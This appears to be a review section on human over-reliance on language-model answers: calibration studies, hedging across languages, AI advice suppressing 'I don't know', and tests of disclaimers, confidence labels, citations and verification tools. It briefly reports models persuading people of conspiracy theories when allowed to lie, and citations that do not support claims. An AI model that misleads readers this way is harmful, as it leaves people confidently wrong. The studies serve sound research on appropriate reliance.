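calibration gap = ECE of the readers' confidence − ECE of the model's confidence

discrimination gap = AUC of the model's confidence − AUC of the readers' confidence

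The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations produced these results:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the questions used | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| ECE, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration gap | 0.160 | 0.137 | 0.024 |
| AUC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
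| Discrimination gap | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.188 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, readers would have trusted the right one more only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' own confidence would have been higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers were also badly calibrated with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mainly because they gave high probabilities to answers that were often wrong.

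On the trivia questions, the calibration gap almost closed, but the discrimination gap was the widest of the three. Readers' average belief was therefore not far off, but they were still poor at telling which answers to believe. The model and the type of question both changed, so the experiment can't show which of them narrowed the calibration gap.

Most participants had little knowledge to check the explanations against. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also answered the questions themselves, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% were not significantly better than the others at judging GPT-3.5's answers (AUC 0.600 against 0.579). But self-rated expertise is a weak substitute for tested expertise,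 and real experts might well do better.

The choice of questions affects how much over-trust the experiment finds. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions evenly across levels of model confidence, which gave them many more doubtful answers than a random selection would have. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment but on 85% of the 5,000 from which they came. A person who estimated an 80% chance that each answer was right would overrate the model by 17 points on the experiment's questions and underrate it by 5 on the full set. Participants could not know that their questions were unusually hard for the model, so part of the measured over-trust may have been a reasonable expectation applied to an unrepresentative sample. This is less of a problem for PaLM 2, because its accuracy on the whole of MMLU (51%) was almost as low as on the experiment's questions.

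The experiment also covers only part of the knowledge illusion, because readers judged whether an answer was right, not whether the model had looked it up.

### Longer explanations and unsure wording

A further 179 participants saw answers that Steyvers and colleagues had altered in two ways. The stated confidence was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and the explanation was long, short or missing. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. With no explanation, a typical reply was "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

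The wording strongly affected people's judgments with all three models. They gave "not sure" answers the lowest probabilities, "somewhat sure" answers higher ones, and "sure" answers the highest. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be chance.

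The unsure explanations differed in content as well as tone, because the model had to give reasons for its doubt and sometimes invented bad ones. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they move at the same velocity. When GPT-3.5 was told to be unsure of this answer, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. A reader who trusted that explanation less may have been responding to the argument rather than to the words "not sure". The nine-word replies avoid this problem because they contain no argument.

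Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, their rule chose "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 0.65, "sure" when it was above 0.75, and "somewhat sure" in between. They used the ratings they already had rather than recruiting new participants, and kept only those where the person had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen.

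| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' ECE, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers' ECE, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Readers' AUC, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers' AUC, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Both measures improved for every model, and readers' AUC moved roughly a third to two thirds of the way towards the model's own. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on these same ratings. When averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the ECE for GPT-3.5's readers was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649, so a little over half of the gain remained. Results were similar when another 81 people rated explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure.

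Judging the model better did not improve participants' own answers. They could now see which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they did not know enough to replace them. Outside the experiment, a reader who doubts an answer can look it up.

### Which results may not carry over to newer models

The over-trust measured in these experiments depends on the models used, which answered about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Current models are far more accurate, and the public has had several more years of experience with language models. The explanations were also artificial, because the model had to justify an answer it had already chosen, whereas a current assistant often generates thinking text first and may add links. Readers might be better at telling right answers from wrong ones if the assistant hedges when it is likely to be wrong, but they might be worse at it if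 the remaining errors are subtler.

The effect of length comes from readers more than from models, so it is more likely to still hold. Developers may even have encouraged it. Steyvers and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, and that post-training models on those preferences would tend to make their text more convincing than it should be.

Evidence from newer models suggests that readers still have trouble telling true from false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. Across several leading models, arguing against the theory had no consistent advantage over arguing for it. People whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more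 informative and reported more trust in AI afterwards than people whose model argued against it.

Truth did have some advantages, since arguments against a conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections could undo the effect of the false arguments. The models were also allowed to lie, and they were trying to persuade people rather than answer a factual question such as someone's birthday. When Costello and colleagues told the models to use only accurate information, the arguments for conspiracies became much less effective. The result therefore shows what readers will accept from a capable model, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary assistant misleads them.

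### Why fluency works as a cue

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in information. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the page. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, counts such effects among the reasons language models can seem designed to deceive.

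How easy a statement is to take in is a reasonable guide to whether it is true. Familiar statements are easier to take in, and people usually meet "Paris is the capital of France" far more often than any false alternative. Fluent prose also tends to reflect knowledge when a person writes it. These connections are loose, but good enough for someone who has no time to check everything.

A language model's fluency is largely unconnected to its accuracy, because its prose is smooth whether the answer is right or wrong. A cue that is the same for every answer can't help readers rank them. Suppose that if all the answers were clumsily written, a reader would estimate a 60% chance of being correct for right answers and 50% for wrong ones, and that polish adds 20 points to both, making them 80% and 70%. The reader's AUC stays the same, but average trust rises by 20 points although the answers are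 no more accurate.

Longer explanations also raised belief in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but that doesn't prove processing fluency was the cause. A paragraph of 115 words takes more effort to read than a nine-word reply, so on a strict reading of the theory people should have believed it less. They may have taken length as a sign of knowledge or care. Reber and Schwarz's result makes it plausible that smooth prose raises belief in a model's answers, but a direct test would have to vary how smooth the prose is while keeping facts and length the same.

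Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, observed something similar in people whose task was to find faults. Evaluators scored answers from several models in three rounds, on questions from different disciplines. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed errors as credible. They also tended to confuse separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. The tasks and scoring forms changed between rounds, so the study can't isolate the effect of good prose, but it suggests that asking people to look for errors is not enough to stop them from judging by form.

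Readers have few alternatives to judging an answer by its form. Magnus reviews the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and concludes that chatbots pose a new kind of problem.

### Reliance on confident wording in other languages

An expression such as "I think" weakens a statement more in some languages than in others. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied both what models write and how people react to it. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. The prompts included examples of how to express certainty or doubt. They then counted how often answers with strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure it is", were wrong.

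To measure reactions, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Every question came with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and the person chose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer. Since nobody saw the model's answer, the opening words were the only part of the reply that could affect the choice.

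Rathi and colleagues multiplied the two results to estimate the risk that somebody relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong:

risk = share of strongly worded answers that people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

| Per cent | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on strong wording | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o wrong despite strong wording | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
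| Risk, GPT-4o | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 34.2 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese readers, since the same bilingual people relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. This is presumably because hedging is normal politeness in Japanese and carries less information. A developer who tested the wording only on English speakers would underestimate the risk to Japanese readers.

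The product is a rough estimate because the reliance figures come from geography questions and the error figures from a different set, and because it assumes people rely equally on right and wrong answers. It also applies only to strongly worded answers, which were less common in Japanese than in Mandarin or German, so the overall risk to a Japanese user could be smaller than the figure in the last column.

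Everyday answers usually contain no wording that signals confidence or doubt, because models rarely add it unless the prompt asks for it. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on a plain reply ("The answer is") even more than on an emphatic one. An assistant therefore only has to leave out signs of doubt for readers to believe it.

### Wrong advice about films

In the experiments so far, participants rated an answer or chose whether to rely on it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measures how people's own answers change when a model's answer is available. Its five experiments included 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an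 AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, for advice. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the model almost always got wrong.

In the first experiment, people without access to AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with access declined 6% of the time. The model sometimes failed to respond, so a second experiment used wrong answers recorded earlier. In that experiment, the figures were 44% without access and 3% with it.

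The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The results, in per cent of questions, were:

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available | Right, no AI | Right, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, with confidence ratings | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
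| The same, with money at stake | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Advice on request, no ratings | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| The same, with money at stake | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Advice shown automatically | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| The same, with money at stake | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Across the three experiments without money, people were right 27.5% of the time on their own and 9.2% of the time with AI available. The advice replaced right answers that people would otherwise have given, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

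One experiment asked people how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, people on their own averaged 29.6 and were right 28% of the time. People with access to AI averaged 75.9 but were right only 10% of the time, so their confidence was 66 points too high. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers did not define the scale as a probability and people also gave a rating when they declined. Still, 75.9 is too high for an accuracy of 10% on any reading of the scale.

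With money at stake, people asked for advice less often (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in the experiment with confidence ratings) and answered more accurately, but they regained little of their willingness to decline. Under this payment rule, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. From the figures in the table, the average person with money at stake in that experiment would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it. This loss was noticeable because the base payment was only 30 pence, but it was too small to show what people would do when they could lose a job over an error.

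Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments showed this. Money raised the rate of declining by at most 9 points, and the increase was clear both with and without AI only in the experiment with advice on request and no confidence ratings. People could therefore resist the advice somewhat when they had a reason to, but most of its effect remained.

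When advice appeared without people asking for it, they declined just as rarely and were right even less often. Of the five experiments, this one most resembles a search engine that puts an AI summary above its results.

### Questions chosen to defeat the model

These experiments show what people do with wrong advice, but ordinary advice is usually right. The researchers asked about minor visual details because few people write about them, so a model trained on text has little to learn from. Step 3.5 Flash was also not among the strongest models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question, which asked what vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right on the others.

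A simple calculation shows how much this matters. In the experiment with confidence ratings, people were right 28% of the time alone and 10% of the time with advice that was nearly always wrong. Suppose that they would be right 95% of the time if the advice were right. If a is the share of questions on which the advice is right, access to AI leaves their accuracy unchanged when

0.95a + 0.10(1 − a) = 0.28

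which gives a ≈ 0.21. A model that got more than about one in five of these questions right would make people more accurate, even if they followed it blindly. The 95% is an assumption, but the conclusion survives any reasonable value. For most questions that people put to a current assistant, following its advice is better than guessing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain why people stopped declining to answer, since the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't quite follow, because whether it is sensible to trust a tool depends on what one knows about it, and the participants knew only that it was an AI model. Someone whose usual assistant gets most trivia right might reasonably be 76% confident in its answers, which would be fair for trivia in general but far too high for these six questions.

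On this view, the participants' main failure was not recognising which questions the model was likely to get wrong. They did not suspect that a model trained on text would probably lack a fact like the colour of a cartoon turtle, and nothing in the reply indicated this. Even so, some of them must have known the right answer and given it up for a wrong one, which is harder to excuse as general trust in the tool. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would decline to answer just as rarely if the advice were mostly right. They see no reason for the effect to be limited to films, since it depends on an answer being available and fluent.

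People also ask questions like these outside experiments. Someone who asks for the title of a little-known researcher's dissertation is in much the same position as the participants, because the model has seen few relevant pages but answers as fluently as it does about a national capital. The experiments give a good indication of what happens when AI misleads people, though they are a poor way to estimate how often that happens.

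### How readers judge their own knowledge

People who use an outside source may also come to overrate what they know themselves. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things, including subjects they had not looked up. The effect therefore can't have come from what they had just read.

The usual explanation is transactive memory. People who live or work together divide up what they need to remember. One knows the family birthdays, another knows how the boiler works, and each only has to remember whom to ask for the rest. This works well, but it can blur the line between what people know and what they can find out. A search engine or chatbot may fill the same role, and it is always available and appears to have an answer for everything.

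Marcoccia and colleagues think their results extend this from information that exists online to false advice. They suggest the risk may be greater than with search, because a chatbot gives one definite answer, while a page of search results might show that sources disagree. They also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied how accurate an AI's answers were. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure removed the effect.

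Neither finding shows that people thought they had known the answers themselves. Participants in the film experiment reported their confidence in "your answer", and someone who had copied the answer from a chatbot could be sure of it without claiming to know anything about the film. Separating confidence in an answer from belief in one's own knowledge would require a question like Fisher's, asking people who had used an assistant how well they could answer a new set of questions without it.

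Kim and colleagues predict that people would overrate themselves in such a test. They argue that it is hard to tell from the conversation who contributed what, because the user makes a vague request, the model returns a finished text, and the two then revise it together. In programming, for instance, they expect that users may take a working script as proof that they could have written or repaired it. They illustrate these hypotheses with examples but report no experimental results. Fisher's experiments, like Rozenblit and Keil's, concerned explanations, and people may be better at remembering whether they knew a single fact, such as a date, before they asked.

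### Distrust and the effect of better models

Readers don't trust every machine by default. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a "negative machine heuristic", the common assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement, although a conversational style can weaken it. People found information about the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen less credible when it came from a chatbot than when it came from a scientist. Readers have also rated text from a language model as clearer and more engaging than other text, but no more trustworthy.

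Such results fit the evidence of over-trust better than they may seem to. Most of them compare a chatbot with some other source, and people can trust a chatbot less than a scientist but still more than its accuracy warrants. Someone can also think chatbots are unreliable in general and still believe a particular answer. General trust ratings can't show whether people trust chatbots too much, because they aren't compared with a measure of the chatbots' accuracy.

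Averages also hide large differences between readers. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to check claims about climate change and rated how credible its replies were. The ratings depended mainly on the reader, and were higher among people who accepted the scientific consensus, followed the subject, were younger or already knew ChatGPT. After allowing for these differences, Wang found that features of the text, such as a positive tone, were also related to credibility. When an experiment finds moderate trust on average, some participants may therefore believe nearly everything while others believe very little.

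People trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake, but they are poor at predicting which related questions it will get right. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) describes a survey in which participants saw whether a person or a model had answered a question correctly, then predicted whether the same person or model would answer a related question correctly. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 predictions on 79 tasks. Participants predicted other people's performance well but models' performance much worse. Wrong answers also changed their opinion of a model more than right ones did.

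The researchers attribute this to models not having the patterns of expertise that people have. Somebody who can invert a matrix can do simple arithmetic, and a historian who knows the details of a treaty knows roughly when it was signed, but a model may manage the harder task and fail the easier one. When errors had serious consequences, very large models such as GPT-4 could do worse than simpler ones, because their good answers led people to use them on related questions where they failed. The survey dates from 2024, and the researchers thought people might improve with experience.

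Greater accuracy would reduce average over-trust even if readers never improved. Suppose that a reader gives every answer 80%, whatever the model, and can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all:

| Model's accuracy | Reader's over-trust | Wrong answers in 100 | Answers to check per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | +25 points | 45 | about 2 |
| 80% | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 95% | −15 points | 5 | 20 |

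With the best of these models, the reader trusts too little on average and meets only a ninth as many errors as with the worst. Many users of current assistants may already be in this position on easy questions. But the reader believes each remaining error as firmly as with the worst models, and has to check 20 answers to find one. Few people will keep checking that many. The more accurate a model becomes, the more its readers would gain from some sign of which answers to check.

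## Choosing what to show readers about confidence and sources

A developer can mark the answers that need checking with a general disclaimer, hedged wording, a confidence score, links to sources or a separate checking tool. Any of these may make readers more cautious without improving their judgement, because a reader who doubts every answer equally still can't tell which ones are wrong.

A reader who doubts an answer may not act on the doubt. Analysis Group (2026), an economics consultancy, describes a review that separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (using it in a decision). Researchers often treat the three as the same, although a sign can increase scepticism without leading anyone to check.

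### A general disclaimer

In January 2026 ChatGPT displayed the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Such a notice should remind people to check, but it is the same for every answer, so it doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

In an experiment published in 2026, researchers in Germany showed 508 people a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. This disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Many people may have missed the disclaimer, since 55% of participants failed a question on what they had been told about the data sources, but excluding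 those people did not change the result.

A warning did have an effect in an experiment with false answers. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had 419 people rate 18 answers each for accuracy. Six answers were true, six contained a minor hallucination and six a major one. For the colour of the sun seen from space, the three versions were white, pale violet and "a brilliant shade of neon green". Half of the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The average ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

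| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major hallucinations | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning widened the gap between true answers and minor hallucinations from 0.69 to 0.87 points, so it helped people tell them apart and did not just lower trust. An identical notice on every answer can do this if it makes people use clues they would otherwise ignore. The false answers here offered plenty of clues, because the researchers had asked a model to invent them. The major ones included phrases like "closely guarded secret", but an error such as a wrong birth date gives readers no clue.

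The two experiments are compatible. Everything in the sunscreen chat was true, and Nahar and colleagues also found that a warning hardly changed ratings of true answers. The sunscreen result therefore doesn't show that disclaimers fail against false information.

Studies of people's decisions are less encouraging than studies of their ratings. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. The 400 participants solved logic problems from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), all three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice in some settings, but they generally did not help people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after making bad decisions.

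### Hedged wording

Hedged wording, unlike a disclaimer, can change from one answer to the next. It should lower readers' confidence in an answer only when the model is likely to be wrong. In the reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording to the model's confidence improved calibration and discrimination.

Hedges that models add unprompted are much less useful. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss three quarters of the errors. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, which gives an AUC of only 0.56. A developer therefore has to base the wording on a better measure of confidence instead of leaving it to the model.

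Small differences in phrasing also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. The participants were answering medical questions and could search the web. Even so, according to *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people with the AI were less accurate overall than people without it.

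Hedging some answers can lead readers to trust the others too much. Once readers learn that "I'm not sure" marks a doubtful answer, they may reasonably assume that an answer without it is reliable. If the developer's confidence measure misses many errors, those errors will appear without a hedge and be more convincing than if no answers were hedged.

### Confidence labels and percentages

A label such as "high confidence", or a percentage, should show a model's confidence more explicitly than hedging does. The largest test so far, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), used interviews, a survey and an experiment in the United States.

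In interviews, eight AI users aged 16 to 29 all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had "double-checked". Several switched between meanings during the interview. A reader who takes "85% confident" to mean "already checked" has less reason to check the answer than one who takes it to mean a 15% risk of error. Showing the number can therefore strengthen the knowledge illusion it was meant to reduce.

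The survey covered 1,000 adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 81% had noticed inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. Nearly everyone reported checking answers at least sometimes, though 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. People who checked mostly searched online or reviewed the chatbot's sources, and seldom asked it for a confidence rating. Knowing when a chatbot was unsure mattered to 79% of respondents for health advice and to 59% for everyday information.

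In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a question and an answer. The questions were how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under a force of 4 newtons, and what dose of the drug labetalol to take for high blood pressure. Each question had a right and a wrong answer. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

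Some people saw no indicator. The rest saw a confidence label, a more prominent label in its own speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons of sources, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. The researchers varied high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right. People then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5:

| Answers shown with a confidence indicator | Average rating |
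|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Right answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |

Labeling an answer as high confidence raised ratings by 0.15 points, with no sign of a larger effect for right answers than for wrong ones. The experiment could not show how much an accurate label would help, but these averages allow an estimate. If every right answer were labeled high confidence and every wrong one low, the label's effect would add to the existing gap between ratings of right and wrong answers, doubling it to about 0.3 points. Given how much individual ratings varied, this would raise readers' AUC from roughly 0.55 to 0.59, so they would still be poor at spotting errors even with a perfect label displayed in this way.

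Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot slightly more with a confidence label or source icons than with a percentage, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. They also rated medical answers as less accurate than other answers, whichever indicator they saw. Warren and colleagues then told everyone whether the answer was right. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust.

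Indicators may still be useful even though the effect vanished. Once people know whether an answer is right, a sign of how likely it is to be right adds nothing. Outside an experiment, readers often never find out, so they act on their first impression. But this experiment measured first impressions of a single screenshot, with nothing at stake and no decision to make, and people might pay more attention to an indicator they used every day.

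Trust also fell further on average after high confidence (0.57 points) than after low confidence (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error especially harshly. Trust may also have fallen further partly because it started higher and had more room to drop.

Showing confidence in more detail does not necessarily help readers. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words. People who saw the shading agreed with the model more often than those who saw nothing (73.0% against 67.4%). Those who saw the diagram opened fewer links and ran fewer searches, apparently because they used it as a substitute for checking. None of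 the displays significantly improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the groups.

One likely reason is that the scores were poor, because the researchers deliberately kept the overconfidence typical of current methods. Given the overconfidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured, developers should replace a model's stated percentage with the share of similarly scored answers that turned out to be right.

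### Links to sources

A link should let readers check the answer for themselves. It also affects readers who never open it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated links from explanations in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a model that was right half the time. The percentages of people who agreed with it were:

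| The model's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| An explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 |

People shown only the model's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with the right answers and lowering it with the wrong ones.

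Whether to show an explanation as well depends on how accurate the model is. If the model is right with probability a, the figures in the table predict these chances that the reader ends up with the right answer:

sources only: 0.734a + 0.318(1 − a)

sources and explanation: 0.799a + 0.231(1 − a)

Adding an explanation to the sources helps readers only when the model's accuracy, a, is above about 0.57. Below that, sources alone work better. With a model that is right 90% of the time, readers would be right 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with both, but they would be right 90% of the time if they accepted every answer. People might reject fewer right answers once they knew how good the model was, but the calculation shows why a developer shouldn't aim only for more scepticism.

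Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source were usually wrong too, but they gave the right answer more often than those who did not (37.0% compared with 24.2%). The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

The links in this experiment all led to real and relevant pages, but the sources that assistants cite often don't support their claims. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were random, and trust was lower when people checked them. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, observed 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot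 in a web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy to the participants, but they felt no need to check the sources cited.

The people who most need the evidence may be the least likely to look at it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29).

Readers could check a claim with less effort if the evidence appeared next to it than if they had to open a page, and Warren and colleagues' interviewees asked for excerpts for this reason. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested something similar in a chatbot that analyses data. The chatbot's citations opened a small window with the steps and results behind each claim. People tended to rate right claims as more accurate and wrong claims as less accurate with these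 citations than with no explanation. Developers should want this pattern, though it is easier to achieve when the evidence is the system's own calculation than when it is a long web page.

### A separate checking tool

A checking tool should get readers who doubt an answer to check it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested several versions of such a tool with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person sent the assistant one question and got false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. The assistant's style was either more or less conversational. Some people had no way to verify the answer, and some saw only a small warning icon. Others had a verification button, which some could ignore and the rest had to click before continuing.

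People found the false information more credible when it came from the more conversational assistant. The icon alone did not reduce trust. McVerry reports that only people who clicked a button became more sceptical, and that nearly half clicked it when they had the choice.

The people who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so it was useful to include a button that people had to click. A larger limitation is that the assistant was always wrong, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the same tool would also reduce trust in true answers.

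Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly, and a button that opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Many accepted wrong answers even though they could easily search, while others distrusted the chatbot when it was right. Whether people checked depended more on their existing attitudes than on the answer, and some always checked while others never did. The chatbot's answers included working links, but people used them to reach only about 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened.

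Visiting other AI sources predicted higher accuracy, but visiting ordinary web pages did not. The researchers had picked questions on which search results conflict and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm an error. For example, the chatbot named a mosquito as the single man-eating animal responsible for the most deaths, when the intended answer was a tigress. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot used a warm style with emojis, which a developer can easily remove.

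Software could also point out contradictions within an answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. Only three questions had such contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. A tool that highlighted contradictions would miss any error that did not contradict the rest of the answer, and readers might assume that an answer without highlights is correct.

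Another option is to send readers to a person, which they seem to prefer. In a second sunscreen experiment, with 1,059 people, the German researchers attributed the same true information to either a chatbot or a scientist. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They rated the information's credibility at 5.38 when it was attributed to the scientist and 4.96 when it was attributed to the chatbot. The named source therefore changed trust without changing accuracy. A label such as "reviewed by an expert" would probably raise trust too, and would mislead readers if the review had been superficial.

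### Choosing wording for three confidence bands

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 1,000 questions like the ones its users ask, and sorts the answers into three bands by the model's confidence. The developer drafts a wording for each band, then shows a sample of answers to readers and asks how likely each one is to be right. After seeing the estimates, the developer rewrites two of the wordings and tests them on new readers. With invented numbers, the results might be:

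| Band | Answers | Right | Draft wording | Readers' estimate | Revised wording | Readers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 96% | "It's X." | 93% | "It's X." | 93% |
| Middle | 200 | 75% | "I think it's X." | 88% | "Probably X, but about one in four answers like this is wrong." | 77% |
| Low | 100 | 40% | "I'm not sure, but X." | 62% | "I don't know. X is a guess, and more likely wrong than right." | 43% |

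The average gap between the readers' estimates and the accuracy, weighted by the size of each band, is now

0.7 × |96 − 93| + 0.2 × |75 − 77| + 0.1 × |40 − 43| = 2.8 points

The gap was 6.9 points with the draft wording. Without any sign, readers who gave every answer an 86% chance of being correct would match the model's overall accuracy almost exactly. But the gap would be 13.8 points, because they would underrate the high band and greatly overrate the low one. A disclaimer that lowered every estimate to 76% would increase the gap to 17.8 points.

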